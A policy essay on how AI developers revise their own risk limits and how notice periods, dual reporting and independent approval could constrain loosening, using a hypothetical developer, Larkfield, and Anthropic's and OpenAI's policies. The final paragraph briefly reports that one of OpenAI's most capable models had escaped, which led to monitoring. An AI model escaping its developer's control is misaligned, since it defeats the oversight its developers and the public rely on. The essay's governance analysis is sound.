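Even without a regulator, developers can restrict how they change their own limits. Larkfield could state in advance that it will review its tolerance only once a year, after a serious incident at any developer, or when a new law requires it. If its headroom ran out in March and it raised the limit in April, readers could check whether any of these had happened. This check would expose a hurried change, but it would reveal very little if the conditions were broad. Anthropic and OpenAI both stated in advance that a rival's behaviour could lead them to lower their safeguards, and each left the judgement of that behaviour to itself. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February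 without waiting for its exception to apply.

Advance notice would make it harder to loosen a limit for a particular release. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it may give no notice. With a 90-day wait, Larkfield couldn't loosen its limit for a model it wanted to release next month, and critics would have time to recalculate its headroom. The proposed limit could also be revised before it took effect, as the EPA's draft rule for Yucca Mountain was. But a company that planned its releases a year ahead could still loosen its limit in time by announcing the change early.

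Reporting headroom under both the old and new limits would show how much of an improvement came from changing the limit. If Larkfield adopted the per-model limit in the same quarter that its risk rose by 20%, its ratio would appear to rise from 0.7 to 2.9, but under the old limit it would have fallen to 0.59. Larkfield should keep reporting against its original limit as well as the most recent one. Otherwise, four changes that each raised headroom by half would together raise it fivefold, and no single report would show the full increase.

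In its August risk report, Anthropic lists the policy changes since the previous report, including both revised thresholds. It also keeps an archive of old safety goals, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. For example, the archive shows that in February Anthropic set a goal for finding jailbreaks, with a target date of January 2027, and completed it in October 2026. Readers can compare the result with the original wording, but they can't calculate how much difference a changed threshold makes, because Anthropic doesn't attach probabilities to the thresholds.

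Reporting both figures wouldn't stop a bad change; somebody must have the power to refuse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust can object, but its consent isn't required. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced in November that four outside organisations had begun working inside it. They are evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which is different from approving a change of limit.

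An independent approver would be most useful when the reason for a change matters more than the calculation, such as when a developer stops covering a threat. But the developer may control when approval is necessary, which weakens the safeguard. Anthropic, for example, needs approval only when it relies on marginal risk, the argument that rivals would create the risk anyway. It could avoid the requirement by recasting that argument as a benefit and saying that its presence makes its rivals safer.

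The PRA's rules for insurers, in SS4/18, cover why and how often an insurer changes its limits. The ban on changing a limit solely to justify an action would apply to Larkfield if it moved to a quarterly limit and could give no reason except an approaching release. It would probably not apply to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, because Anthropic gave a reason that didn't depend on any single model. The longer testing interval of 2024 is a borderline case because it followed a missed deadline, but Anthropic could cite the quality of its tests.

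Anthropic has a similar rule for its safety goals. It says it will try not to make them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It doesn't apply this rule to its thresholds, though it easily could.

How often an AI developer changes its risk limits is less informative than how often an insurer does. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, which would look alarming at an insurer. But one version gave the trust new powers, and another introduced a requirement to disclose every redaction. A supervisor should count only the changes that increase headroom.

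### Allowing justified changes

A developer may have good reasons to change the form of its limit. Larkfield approves releases one model at a time, so a limit per model would be easier to use. It could adopt one and convert the number at the same time, using the last column of the table. With five equal models and a limit of 1 in 50,000 each, its headroom ratio would still be 0.7 on the day of the change. If it added a sixth model, the limit for each would have to fall to 1 in 60,000. If Larkfield wanted a looser limit than the conversion gives, it would have to argue openly that more risk was acceptable.

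Some conversions are more reliable than others. Converting an annual limit to a quarterly one is simple arithmetic when the probabilities are small. Converting to a different severity depends on the square-root assumption, and converting from the mean to the median depends on the standard deviation staying the same. An independent reviewer should check the last two conversions, and Larkfield should recalculate them whenever the assumptions change.

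A developer that thinks a threat is negligible can keep it in the total, because a negligible threat barely changes the headroom ratio. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy in version 3.0 without explaining why, and GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have concluded they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If Larkfield reached that conclusion about a threat and put its risk at 0.001 in 10,000, leaving it in would reduce the ratio by less than 0.1%.

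Larkfield should be able to tighten its limit immediately. OpenAI would have gained nothing by waiting 90 days before monitoring its most capable models after one had escaped. But a developer could describe almost any mixed change as tightening, and Anthropic's revised weapons threshold shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change tightens or loosens a limit. Larkfield could skip the notice period only if the change didn't increase its headroom for any threat. Any other change would need notice, independent approval and at least a year of reports under both limits.
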